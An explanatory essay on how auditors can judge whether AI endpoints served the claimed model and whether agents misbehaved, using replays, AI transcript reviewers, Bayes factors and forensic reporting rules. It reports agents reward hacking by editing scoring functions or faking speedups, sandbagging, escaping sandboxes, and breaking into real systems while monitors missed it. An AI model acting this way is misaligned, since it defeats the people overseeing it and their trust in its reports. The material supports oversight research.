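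Replay never matches perfectly across different machines, because computers round, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1000. Adding the two 4s first and then the 1000 gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that a graphics processor (GPU) may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling at once, so a customer's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

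These differences are tiny, but they can change which of two closely matched tokens the model picks. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested five models at temperature zero, where the model always takes its most probable token, and found that processing a request alongside others changed 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens. Once a token changes, the model continues from a different text, so the rest of the answer usually changes too. At 0.7% per token, about 59% of 128-token answers would contain at least one change. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and Kumar R, 2026) found a similar rate in a small Qwen model, where three routine ways of speeding up or grouping the work changed 60% to 69% of 128-token answers, while repeating the calculation in exactly the same way changed none. A rerun that gives a different text is therefore weak evidence that an agent deviated from its claimed policy.

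The size of a mismatch is more informative. In *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026), honest runs diverged at 47 distinct points. The top two logits were exactly tied at 25 of these points, and the largest gap at any of the 47 was 0.023, compared with a median gap of 3.0 over all positions. Token-DiFR gives such near-ties a score close to zero. But honest runs can also produce large mismatches. In one of the five models that Chu and colleagues tested, about 10% of the changes involved a token outside the other run's top 50.

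Operators can remove most of this noise, but doing so can slow serving. *EigenAI* (2026) reports identical results in 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of GPU, though a different type still gave slightly different logits. Gond and colleagues found that one popular serving program lost 56% of its speed in a test of its deterministic mode.

### Detection rates and a test of five companies

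Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on three models, with about a million tokens for most settings. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three, when the honest answers came from two types of GPU. It covers only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%. A value of 1 means perfect separation of honest and deviating batches, and 0.5 means no better than chance.

| Deviation | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
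|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model quantized to 4 bits | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model's working memory stored in 8 bits | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The test missed the temperature change because benign differences between GPU types affected the average score more than the change did. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change.

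Karvonen and colleagues also tried the method on five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. They used temperature zero, which needs no seed, and collected about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's score was consistent with the nearly full precision it advertised, and Silicon Flow's was consistent with its advertised 8-bit version. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra turned out to use an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat a high score as evidence of a different specification rather than poor quality. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) likewise notes that an operator's routine changes can alter an endpoint that the operator still regards as serving the same model.

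Temperature-zero checks are easy to evade, because an operator can serve the real model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at other temperatures. Full replay requires the model's weights, the complete prompt and the seed. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that customers of closed models have none of these, and proposes that the operator attach a cryptographic proof to each answer instead. At the default settings, the proof system would still accept an answer if just under half of the computation behind it was wrong.

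### How much the seed adds

The results for Llama 3.1 8B allow a direct comparison of Bayes factors. Honest endpoints matched the verifier's token about 99% of the time, and a 4-bit copy about 92%. A 300-token answer from the 4-bit copy would therefore contain about 24 mismatches. If mismatches are independent, the Bayes factor for the 4-bit copy is

(0.08 / 0.01)²⁴ × (0.92 / 0.99)²⁷⁶ ≈ 8 × 10¹².

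Without the seed, an auditor can still calculate how improbable each token was. The negative log-probability averaged 0.50 for honest text and 0.56 for the 4-bit copy, but individual tokens varied with a standard deviation above 0.9. Over 300 tokens, the gap between the averages is only about one standard error, which gives a typical Bayes factor of about 2. Counting tokens that the claimed sampling settings should have excluded works better. These made up about 0.9% of the 4-bit copy's tokens and 0.05% of honest ones. Finding three of them in 300 tokens gives a Bayes factor of about 460, which is less than a ten-billionth of the Bayes factor with the seed.

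Most of the variation in unseeded text comes from the random draws, which don't depend on whether the operator quantized the model. The seed lets the verifier subtract that variation. It also blocks an easy way to cheat. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit copy until its average log-probability matched that of honest text. A test based on that average then did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still worked.

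The verifier should report the mismatches themselves, not just a flag, because a flag with a 1% false-alarm rate has a Bayes factor of at most 100.

The large Bayes factors from a replay also depend on a correct description of honest behaviour. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest endpoints running the serving program vLLM matched the verifier on 97% to 100% of tokens, while a 4-bit copy matched on 93%. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the unquantized model with Hugging Face's software, it matched on 95%. A verifier who assumes that honest endpoints mismatch on 2% of tokens would typically find 150 mismatches in 3,000 tokens from the Hugging Face version, and would calculate a Bayes factor of about 6 × 10¹⁶ in favour of the 4-bit copy over an honest endpoint. If the verifier also considers the unquantized model running on Hugging Face's software, the same mismatches favour that explanation over the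 4-bit copy by about 26,000 to 1.

The fault may also lie in the reference. *TokTier* (2026) compared a new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) with a widely used one and found that their outputs differed in 39 of 40 sampled sessions. A comparison of five implementations showed that the widely used tokenizer was wrong. It gave different tokens for the same text if it had already processed a long opening part of that text. An auditor who used it as the reference could have accused the operators of 39 honest sessions.

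### Thai characters in English answers

Even when the verifier has ruled out rounding, unusual software and a faulty reference, the result shows only that the endpoint deviated, not why. In August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude endpoints deviated in ways that would have looked damning in a replay. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the deviations to three overlapping faults.

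On 25 August Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so some users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer. The fault affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when the company reversed the change. A separate compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. (Karvonen and colleagues describe these two as a single bug.) The third fault, which began on 5 August, sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. If one of a user's requests went to the wrong servers, later ones were likely to go there too, so some users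 had many bad answers while others noticed nothing.

Anthropic denies that it ever lowers quality to cope with demand. A company that had done so would probably deny it too, so the denial is weak evidence. The details of the fault are better evidence. The foreign characters saved the company nothing, and they appeared only on one type of server, starting with a new configuration and ending when Anthropic removed it.

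### From deviation to intent

An adjudicator who wants to know about intent has to compare at least three hypotheses. Suppose that, before the replay, there is a 97% chance that the operator served the model as claimed, a 2.5% chance of a fault and a 0.5% chance of deliberate substitution. The replay then turns up mismatches that have a probability of one in a million if the operator served the model as claimed, and 0.3 under either of the other hypotheses. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the evidence, and dividing by the sum of the three products, gives the posteriors:

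| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the evidence | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Served as claimed | 97% | 0.000001 | 0.00000097 | 0.01% |
| Fault | 2.5% | 0.3 | 0.0075 | 83% |
| Deliberate substitution | 0.5% | 0.3 | 0.0015 | 17% |

The operator's claim has only about 1 chance in 9,300 of being true. But a fault is still five times as likely as substitution, as it was before the replay, so the probability that the operator cheated is only about 17%. An accuser who concludes that the operator almost certainly cheated because the claim is almost certainly false is ignoring the more likely explanation, a fault.

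A longer replay would not help distinguish a fault from deliberate substitution. Even if the evidence had a probability of one in a trillion under the claim, the posteriors would still be 83% for a fault and 17% for substitution, because the mismatches are equally probable under both. To reach 95% for substitution, the adjudicator needs further evidence that is at least 95 times as probable under substitution as under a fault.

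The mismatched tokens themselves can provide some of the evidence. If the verifier replays the answer with a suspected cheaper model and the same seed, and 99% of the tokens now match, the endpoint almost certainly served that model. Thai words in English answers are evidence against a substitution, since a cheaper model would hardly ever write them either. Identifying the substitute does not show intent, because a routing error can also send requests to the wrong model.

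Mismatches that begin with a software release are consistent with a fault, but also with a deliberate switch to a cheaper model, since that requires a change too. It is stronger evidence of a fault if the operator fixed the problem before anyone complained. Public records made at the time, such as Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a dated log of its investigation, are more useful than an explanation written after an accusation.

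Mismatches that occur only on particular hardware usually favour a fault over substitution. Suppose all the mismatches come from one type of chip, and the adjudicator thinks this is 60% likely if there was a fault and 10% likely if there was substitution. The odds in favour of a fault rise from 5:1 to 30:1, and the probability of substitution falls to about 3%. The 10% allows for an operator who puts quantized copies only on chips with little memory.

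The adjudicator should also ask who gained from the mismatches. Mismatches concentrated in busy hours could come from either substitution or a fault. A 4-bit copy saves money, and an operator has most reason to use one when demand is high, but Anthropic's compiler bug also appeared only at certain batch sizes, which depend on how many requests arrive together. Mismatches that affect other users but not known auditors are much harder to explain as a fault. If that pattern has a probability of 0.3 under substitution and 0.003 under a fault, the Bayes factor is 100, which would raise the probability of substitution from 17% to 95%. An internal message ordering the switch would be even stronger evidence.

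Some cases have both deliberate and accidental causes. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had become worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March to make answers faster, and introduced a caching bug on 26 March. Anthropic adds that an instruction to write more briefly, added on 16 April, also hurt code quality. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, they looked like one general decline. The company chose the first change, caused the second by mistake, and chose the third without intending its effect on quality. Whether the first was a deviation depends on what the company had promised its customers.

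Intent can also change. An operator that learns of an accidental substitution and leaves it running to save money is deviating deliberately from then on, so the adjudicator needs to know when the operator found out as well as how the fault began.

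## Reviewing agent transcripts for rare misconduct

A replay can show whether an endpoint served the right model, but an agent that runs on the right model can still cheat at its task. To find out whether it did, someone has to read the *transcript*, the record of the agent's instructions, reasoning, commands and results. A transcript may also contain evidence of intent, because agents sometimes write down why they are breaking a rule. But there is far too much for people to read. After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the investigators spent roughly $400,000 to have AI models do most of the reading.

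### The MALT transcripts

The research organisation METR (2025) built MALT, a set of labelled transcripts, to measure how well AI reviewers detect misconduct. It has 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. Most of the misconduct in it is either *reward hacking*, which means getting a good score by evading the rules of the task, or *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing worse than one could. In one example of reward hacking, an agent that had to make a training script run faster skipped the training and submitted a link to the original model.

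METR found 103 natural examples of reward hacking by searching for suspicious scores and for words such as "cheating", and people checked each one. It found no severe natural cases of sandbagging, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks secretly and had another model delete any mention of that instruction from the reasoning. This produced most of the 1,505 staged transcripts. People also checked 1,014 honest transcripts for comparison.

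An AI reviewer scores each transcript from 0 to 10 and flags it if the score reaches a threshold. METR set the threshold so that reviewers flagged 5% of honest transcripts, which was about as many false alarms as its staff could look into. At that threshold, the best reviewers caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. Some of the missed cases were blatant. One reviewer gave a 0 to an agent that had slowed down the clock so that its program seemed a thousand times faster.

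In October 2026 Hall and Thompson repeated the tests with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to review the transcripts. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71% to 81% for sandbagging. GPT-5 was also METR's best reviewer, so the rise from 87% to 98% probably comes from the small number of examples or a difference in procedure, not a better model.

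The sandbagging figures may be too optimistic. METR says its staged examples are often obvious, and an agent that sandbagged on its own initiative might hide it better.

### What a flag means

An accuser might reason that a reviewer with a 5% false-alarm rate is right 95% of the time, so a flagged agent is 95% likely to have cheated. This is the prosecutor's fallacy. With a detection rate of 98%, a flag has a Bayes factor of 0.98 / 0.05, or 19.6, and what it means depends on how common misconduct is. The table shows what to expect from 100,000 transcripts:

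| Transcripts with misconduct | Real cases flagged | Honest transcripts flagged | Share of flags that are real | Share after a second, independent flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,800 | 4,500 | 69% | 98% |
| 1% | 980 | 4,950 | 17% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 4,995 | 2% | 28% |

A higher detection rate would barely change these shares. At a base rate of 1%, raising detection from METR's 87% to 98% increases the share of flags that are real from 15% to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5%, with detection still at 98%, would raise that share to 66%.

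It is hard to check that a reviewer's false-alarm rate is that low. If misconduct occurs in 0.1% of transcripts, half the flags will be real only if the false-alarm rate is also about 0.1%, or about one false alarm among MALT's 1,014 honest transcripts. METR presumes another 8,229 transcripts are honest, but it expects about 6% of those labels, nearly 500, to be wrong. A flag on any of the 8,229 might therefore be a false alarm or real misconduct that METR missed.

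OpenTools reports the study's estimate for review at scale as 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, or 1.5 per catch. This ratio is hard to interpret without the base rate. If a reviewer catches 98% of misconduct and wrongly flags 5% of clean transcripts, a ratio of 1.5 implies that about 3.3% of transcripts contain misconduct. At a base rate of 1%, the same reviewer would raise about five false alarms per catch, and at 0.1%, about 51.

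Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are not yet suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case of misconduct, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. The second conclusion is doubtful when misconduct is rare, even if the analyst corrects the flag rate for the reviewer's errors. If 0.1% of transcripts contained misconduct, the reviewer would flag 5.09% of all transcripts, compared with 5% if none did. The difference is 0.09 percentage points, but a false-alarm rate measured on about a thousand honest transcripts has a margin of error of roughly 1.3 points either way.

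Large operators are especially likely to face misleading flag counts. An operator with 1,000 transcripts should expect about 50 flags if all of them are honest and about 59 if its agent cheated in 1% of them. A count of 59 favors 1% cheating over none by a Bayes factor of only about 2.2, though it sounds damning on its own.

### A second reviewer

The last column of the table shows the results if a second reviewer with the same error rates checks every flagged transcript. At a base rate of 1%, the second reviewer confirms 960 of the 980 real cases and wrongly confirms 5% of the 4,950 false alarms, or about 248. Real cases then make up 80% of the confirmed transcripts, compared with 17% of those first flagged.

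As with repeated audits of an endpoint, adding a second reviewer works only if the reviewers' errors are independent, which is unlikely when two similar language models read the same text. For instance, both may flag an agent that edited a test file for a good reason. Suppose the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's false alarms. About 2,475 honest transcripts are then flagged twice, and only 28% of the twice-flagged transcripts are real cases. The second flag has a Bayes factor of about 2, instead of the 19.6 it would have if the errors were independent.

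Similar reviewers can also miss the same misconduct. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that its environment was a simulation. New monitors that Anthropic later ran on the transcript accepted this reasoning and missed the incident. The Hugging Face investigators likewise found that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the ..." it was reviewing. Adding another monitor that reads the same reasoning may do little to catch such cases.

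A second check is more useful if it relies on different evidence from the first. Hall and Thompson describe a transcript in which OpenAI's o3, asked to build a system for solving programming problems, edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. All their reviewers flagged it. An investigator could confirm such a flag by comparing the scoring function with the original and running the submission through a clean copy. An honest agent whose transcript looked suspicious would pass this check, because the result doesn't depend on how the transcript reads.

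### Misconduct that a single transcript does not reveal

METR warns that real sandbagging may look like the work of a weaker model, so detecting it requires comparing performance across many tasks. Stein, Brown and colleagues make the same point about misuse campaigns and covert sabotage in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*. An auditor can detect some of these only by analysing several transcripts together. In the simple case of the purchasing agent, the 15% policy permits each of the nine affiliated purchases individually, so a reviewer has nothing to flag until they count the purchases.

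Reading a whole project closely may not be enough either. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors raised a flag in 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged transcripts and 17 of 49 audits of benign ones. At those rates, if 1% of transcripts were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of flags would come from sabotaged transcripts.

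### Misconduct rates in tests

An adjudicator who needs a base rate may use the rates AI companies publish from their own tests, but these vary widely between models. In a simulated security test that Anthropic modelled on its incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved roughly 30% of the time. If these were base rates, a flag with a Bayes factor of 19.6 would mean a 99% probability of misconduct for Mythos 5 and 89% for the newer models.

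But they are not base rates for ordinary use, because Anthropic built the test to see whether models would repeat the misconduct. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes another Anthropic test, which gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened *sandboxes* (isolated environments meant to limit what an agent can reach). Something that would help them finish the task is placed outside the sandbox. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the agent, reduced this by up to 96%. Two operators using the same model could therefore have very different rates, depending on how they set it up.

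The base rate also depends on what counts as misconduct. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newer models reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios but misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%. An accuser who alleges misuse but cites the rate of reaching outside uses a prior at least thirteen times too high.

Measured rates of misconduct can vary widely between tests of the same model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, compared with roughly 80% in the company's simulation. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely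 in ordinary use. The company has an interest in saying so, but its reason is a good one, since the model was told to carry out a cyberattack in these tests and few customers ask for that.

Tests can also make a model look better than it is, if it recognises the test and behaves well for that reason. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction. Without one, an adjudicator can't correct the rate of misconduct found in tests.

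MALT's label counts are also a poor source of base rates. The 103 natural reward hacks make up 0.9% of the set, but METR searched for them deliberately and warns that its label frequencies are not meaningful base rates.

### Alerts and incidents in real use

Monitoring real work avoids the problem of artificial scenarios. In March 2026 OpenAI reported on about five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. An AI monitor had reviewed tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by the company's own planned tests. It raised none at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for misconduct such as coherent scheming.

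If there were 20 million runs, the false-alarm rate for moderate alerts was only about 0.005%, even if all 1,000 alerts were false. A reviewer with MALT's 5% false-alarm rate would have raised a million false alarms. OpenAI's monitor evidently applies a much stricter standard before it raises a moderate alert, and a stricter standard usually misses more misconduct.

Estimating how common the misconduct was requires knowing what share of it the monitor caught, which is unknown. Suppose 300 of the alerts were genuine. If the monitor catches 90% of such misconduct, there were about 333 cases, or 1 in 60,000 runs. If it catches only 3%, there were 10,000 cases, or 1 in 2,000. The alert count is consistent with both rates, and it excludes any misconduct that the monitor rated below moderate. OpenAI found that the monitor had flagged everything its employees reported and more, but employees are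 most likely to notice the obvious cases.

Security teams sometimes publish the share of alerts that turn out to be genuine. This is easy to mistake for the base rate, which is the share of all activity that poses a genuine risk. In vendor data from The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), 5.8% of AI-related security alerts were classified as genuine risks and 94.1% as noise. If the alerts came from a detector as good as the best MALT reviewers, only about 0.3% of the AI activity would pose a genuine risk.

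To look for more incidents like the four break-ins it already knew about, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from its tests and model training for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that had them. The search found those four incidents again, involving seven runs in total, and no others as severe. A reviewer with a 5% false-alarm rate would have wrongly flagged about 460,000 of the 9.2 million, so a search on this scale is practical only with a far lower rate.

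Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, but this badly understates the risk in security tests accidentally connected to the internet. About 98% of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so those agents probably had no opportunity to attack a real system. The search found all four known incidents, but this is weak evidence that it missed nothing, since a method that detects only half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth incident because it left out a group of transcripts that also turned out to have internet access. An error rate measured on a set like MALT doesn't account for transcripts left out of the search.

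Lists of known incidents can't show how often misconduct occurs because they have no denominator. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, but nobody knows how many runs produced them. METR took 18 from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting from over 100 instances of cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies supplied two anonymously. The sources also distort any comparison between companies. Twenty-one of the incidents came from Anthropic's published safety reports and three from an OpenAI blog post, which may mean only that Anthropic published more detail. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or chose not to report.

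The list is still useful for deciding which alternative policies to take seriously. For example, 25 of the incidents involved both exceeding the task's limits and deceiving the user, so an accuser who alleges that combination is describing a known kind of misconduct. But an adjudicator can't use the list to work out whether such behaviour occurs in one run in a hundred or one in a million.

### Sampling the operator's own transcripts

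An adjudicator with access to the operator's other transcripts can estimate a more relevant base rate by having people read a random sample. The sample has to include transcripts the AI reviewer did not flag. If people read only flagged transcripts, they can estimate how many flags are false but not how many cases the reviewer missed.

Suppose an operator has 100,000 transcripts from similar tasks, and the reviewer flags 5,930 of them. People read 300 of the flagged transcripts and find misconduct in 50, which suggests about 990 real cases among all those flagged. They also read 300 of the 94,070 unflagged transcripts and find none. With 95% confidence, the misconduct rate among unflagged transcripts is therefore below about 1%, which could still mean up to about 940 missed cases. The overall misconduct rate is probably about 1% to 2%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged transcripts,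 so reading more of those would narrow the range fastest.

In these readings, 50 of the 300 flagged transcripts contained misconduct, so another typical flagged transcript from this operator has about a 17% chance of containing it, whatever the reviewer's error rates on MALT. That chance is a good reason to read the transcript, but it is far too low to uphold an accusation on the flag alone.

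## Forensic rules for reporting a Bayes factor

An analyst who has calculated a Bayes factor must explain it to an adjudicator who may never have seen one. Forensic scientists have long had the same task in court. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) sets out rules for this task in its guidance for experts in criminal cases in England and Wales.

ISO's *Forensic sciences — Part 4* (2025) is an international standard on the same subject that covers every forensic discipline, whether the opinion comes from human judgement or a statistical model. *Best practice for forensic anthropology reporting*, a 2026 statement by a European society, describes the standard's method as the likelihood-ratio framework, based on Bayes' theorem. The Regulator considers the UK guidance broadly compatible with the standard but more specific in places. Neither the standard nor the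 UK guidance binds people who audit AI agents, but most of the rules can be applied to such audits.

The ISO standard exempts observations that answer the question directly, such as a chemical test that identifies a drug. A configuration file that sets the purchasing agent's affiliated rate to 40% would come close to a direct answer, but the rules matter when the analyst has only the log.

### Two propositions, fixed in advance

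An expert must compare two propositions that cannot both be true, typically the prosecution's and the defence's, to report how strong the evidence is. An expert with only one proposition may not claim that the findings support it. The Forensic Science Regulator also warns such experts against the phrase "consistent with", because the findings may be just as consistent with the alternative.

In a criminal case, the missing proposition is usually the defence's, since a suspect can refuse to comment. In a dispute over an agent, the operator has already stated a policy, but the accuser often has not named an alternative. Under these rules, an accuser who has only a p-value cannot say that the log supports deviation from that policy.

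If a suspect stays silent, the expert can devise a stand-in for the defence's account, but must say that the suspect did not provide it and offer to redo the evaluation if the suspect later gives an account. The Regulator cautions that a stand-in which merely denies the accusation may tend to give the highest likelihood ratio. Similarly, when an operator has not explained a strange log, an analyst whose stand-in is the claimed policy running perfectly, without ordinary faults such as a corrupted price feed, will overstate the evidence.

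Experts should also work out before the examination how probable each possible result would be under each proposition. For 20 independent purchases, with a claimed rate of 15% and an alternative of 40%, every additional affiliated purchase multiplies the Bayes factor by about 3.8:

| Affiliated purchases in 20 | Bayes factor for the 40% policy |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 10 |
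| 9 | 148 |
| 10 | 560 |

An accuser who files this table before opening the log cannot adjust the alternative afterwards to fit the log. The table also shows whether the log is worth analysing. With only three purchases, a count of zero would give a Bayes factor of 0.35 and a count of one would give 1.3, so the log would probably not settle the accusation. If every possible result would give a Bayes factor near 1, the Regulator tells experts to advise the client that the method may not address the issue.

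Experts should reconsider the propositions if the findings are very improbable under both. Nine affiliated purchases in twenty, for example, are improbable under both the 15% policy and a 90% policy. An analyst who reported only a Bayes factor of more than 1,600 in favour of the 15% policy would hide the likelier explanation that the agent followed neither policy.

Taken literally, this rule would apply to every long log, since the log's exact sequence of actions is improbable under nearly any policy. For an agent, the analyst should instead check whether a summary of the log, such as the number of affiliated purchases, is extreme under both policies. Nine affiliated purchases is not extreme under the 40% policy, where the expected number is eight.

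### How precise the number should be

The Forensic Science Regulator prefers experts to report a Bayes factor as a number rather than in words when there are enough data, with more precision when the data are better. With a large, relevant and reliable data set, the expert gives two significant figures, or one if the ratio is below 10. With limited data that another expert can inspect, the expert gives an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times", and a verbal equivalent. An expert who relies on experience alone gives only words and must acknowledge that other experts may differ. If the probabilities come from more than one of these sources, the expert follows the rule for the least precise one.

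For the purchasing agent, the two policies give the probabilities, but the assumption that purchases are independent needs evidence. An analyst who has tested that assumption on thousands of the agent's other purchases can report a Bayes factor of 150. One who has tested it on a few dozen should report "between one hundred and one thousand times", and one who has not tested it should give no number.

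The European network of forensic institutes (ENFSI) has stricter guidelines. According to *Current state*, a 2026 review of DNA reporting, ENFSI requires experts to assign a numerical probability and holds that no assessment is possible without a likelihood ratio. The UK and Australian guidelines allow words instead of numbers in some circumstances. Numbers that weren't based on good data have caused problems in English courts. Slaw's *Probability, Nike Trainers, and Murder* (2011) discusses *R v T*, in which the Court of Appeal overturned a murder conviction that had relied on a shoeprint. The print's value as evidence depended on how common that kind of shoe was.

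The guidance forbids converting words back into numbers. If a report contains only the phrase "much more probable", an adjudicator must not look up the corresponding range, 100 to 1,000, and multiply the prior odds by a number within it. The expert may have chosen the phrase from experience, without calculating a Bayes factor.

Experts should also not see information irrelevant to their task, such as previous convictions. For agents, the analyst who calculates the Bayes factor should not see the operator's record of past deviations. That record belongs in the prior, and it would count twice if it also influenced the analyst's judgement of, for example, which purchases to classify as affiliated.

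### Which policy, what happened and whether it was wrongful

The Forensic Science Regulator asks experts to state the level of the issue they are addressing. One of the four levels concerns only DNA. The other three correspond to questions about agents:

| Level | Forensic question | Question about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Did this shoe leave the mark? | Which policy produced the log? |
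| Activity | Did the suspect kick the door in? | What was done to make the agent follow that policy? |
| Offence | Was it burglary? | Was it wrongful? |

A Bayes factor from the log usually addresses only the source level. To address the activity level, the analyst needs other information, such as configuration histories, release dates and staff messages. The Regulator encourages experts to give opinions about activities when they have enough information, but warns that these opinions are particularly sensitive to new facts. The court decides questions of dishonesty or recklessness. If a party presses an expert to answer them, the expert should prefer "apologetic silence" to "giving misleading answers".

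The level that matters can change during a dispute. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* (Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues, 2022) describes a stolen car that hit a group of pedestrians. Two men admit they were in the car, but each says the other was driving. A likelihood ratio for whose DNA was in the car no longer helps, because nobody disputes that both men were there. The court needs to know how probable the DNA on each airbag is if the first man was driving, and how probable it is if the second man was.

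Similarly, suppose the operator concedes that its agent followed a 40% policy but blames a software update. The Bayes factor of 148 no longer matters, because both sides accept the claim it supported. Suppose the analyst then finds that the higher rate began within an hour of the update. If that timing has a probability of 0.5 when the update caused the change and 0.02 when a manager ordered it, the finding favours the update by 25 to 1. This is evidence about what happened, but whether the operator should have noticed the change sooner is a question for the adjudicator.

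### A model report on the purchasing agent

The report below follows these rules. It assumes that the accuser named the 40% policy before seeing the log and that the analyst could test independence on a large sample of other purchases.

> This report addresses which policy produced 20 purchases that the operator's agent made in September, not why the agent followed that policy or whether anyone acted wrongfully. The operator states that the agent picks an affiliated supplier at random for 15% of purchases. The accuser alleges that the rate in September was 40%, and named this figure before either party opened the log. The agent picked an affiliated supplier 9 times, which has a probability of 0.16 under the 40% policy and 0.0011 under the 15% policy. The result is therefore about 150 times more probable under the 40% policy. The analyst used the complete log for September and assumed that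 the agent chose a supplier separately for each purchase. In 5,000 other purchases by the same agent, the analyst found no tendency to stay with the previous supplier. If the agent had instead chosen suppliers for about two purchases at a time, the ratio would be about 12. The ratio also depends on the alleged rate. It is between about 60 and 160 for rates from 30% to 60%, and about 7 for a rate of 20%. For rates above about 78%, the log favours the operator's stated policy. The analyst has not evaluated other explanations, such as an error in the prices the agent received, and will do so if the operator puts one forward. The ratio of 150 describes how strongly the log favours one policy over the other. It is not the probability that the agent deviated, and it does not show that deviation is more likely than not. That also depends on the other evidence and on how often such operators deviate,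 which the analyst has not considered.

The warning against the prosecutor's fallacy in the last paragraph is the most important part. The Forensic Science Regulator recommends a similar warning in every report of this kind.

The figure of 12 is a rough estimate. If 20 purchases reflect only about ten separate choices, they contain about half as much evidence, and halving the evidence means taking the square root of the Bayes factor.

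### *R v Adams* and the jurors who had to do the sums

The model report leaves the prior to the adjudicator. At Denis Adams's rape trial in 1995, an English court let the defence's expert teach jurors to supply a prior and do the rest of the calculation themselves. Adams's DNA matched the attacker's, but the victim did not pick him out at an identity parade and said he did not look like her attacker, and his girlfriend gave him an alibi. The prosecution put the probability that an unrelated man would match at 1 in 200 million, while the defence argued it could be as high as 1 in 2 million.

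Dawid (2008), in *Statistics and the Law*, reconstructs the calculation. About 150,000 local men were of a suitable age, and allowing for an attacker from elsewhere raises this to 200,000. Before the DNA evidence, the odds that Adams was guilty were about 1 to 200,000. The defence's likelihood ratio of 2 million turns these into odds of 10 to 1 in favour of guilt, a probability of 91%.

The statistician Peter Donnelly then showed the jurors how to include the defence evidence, using figures that they could replace with their own. The victim's failure to identify Adams might have a probability of 10% if he was guilty and 90% if he was innocent, and the alibi evidence might have probabilities of 25% and 50%. Together, these two pieces of evidence divide the odds of guilt by 18, which lowers the probability of guilt to about 36%. With the prosecution's match probability of 1 in 200 million,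 the same calculation gives 98%.

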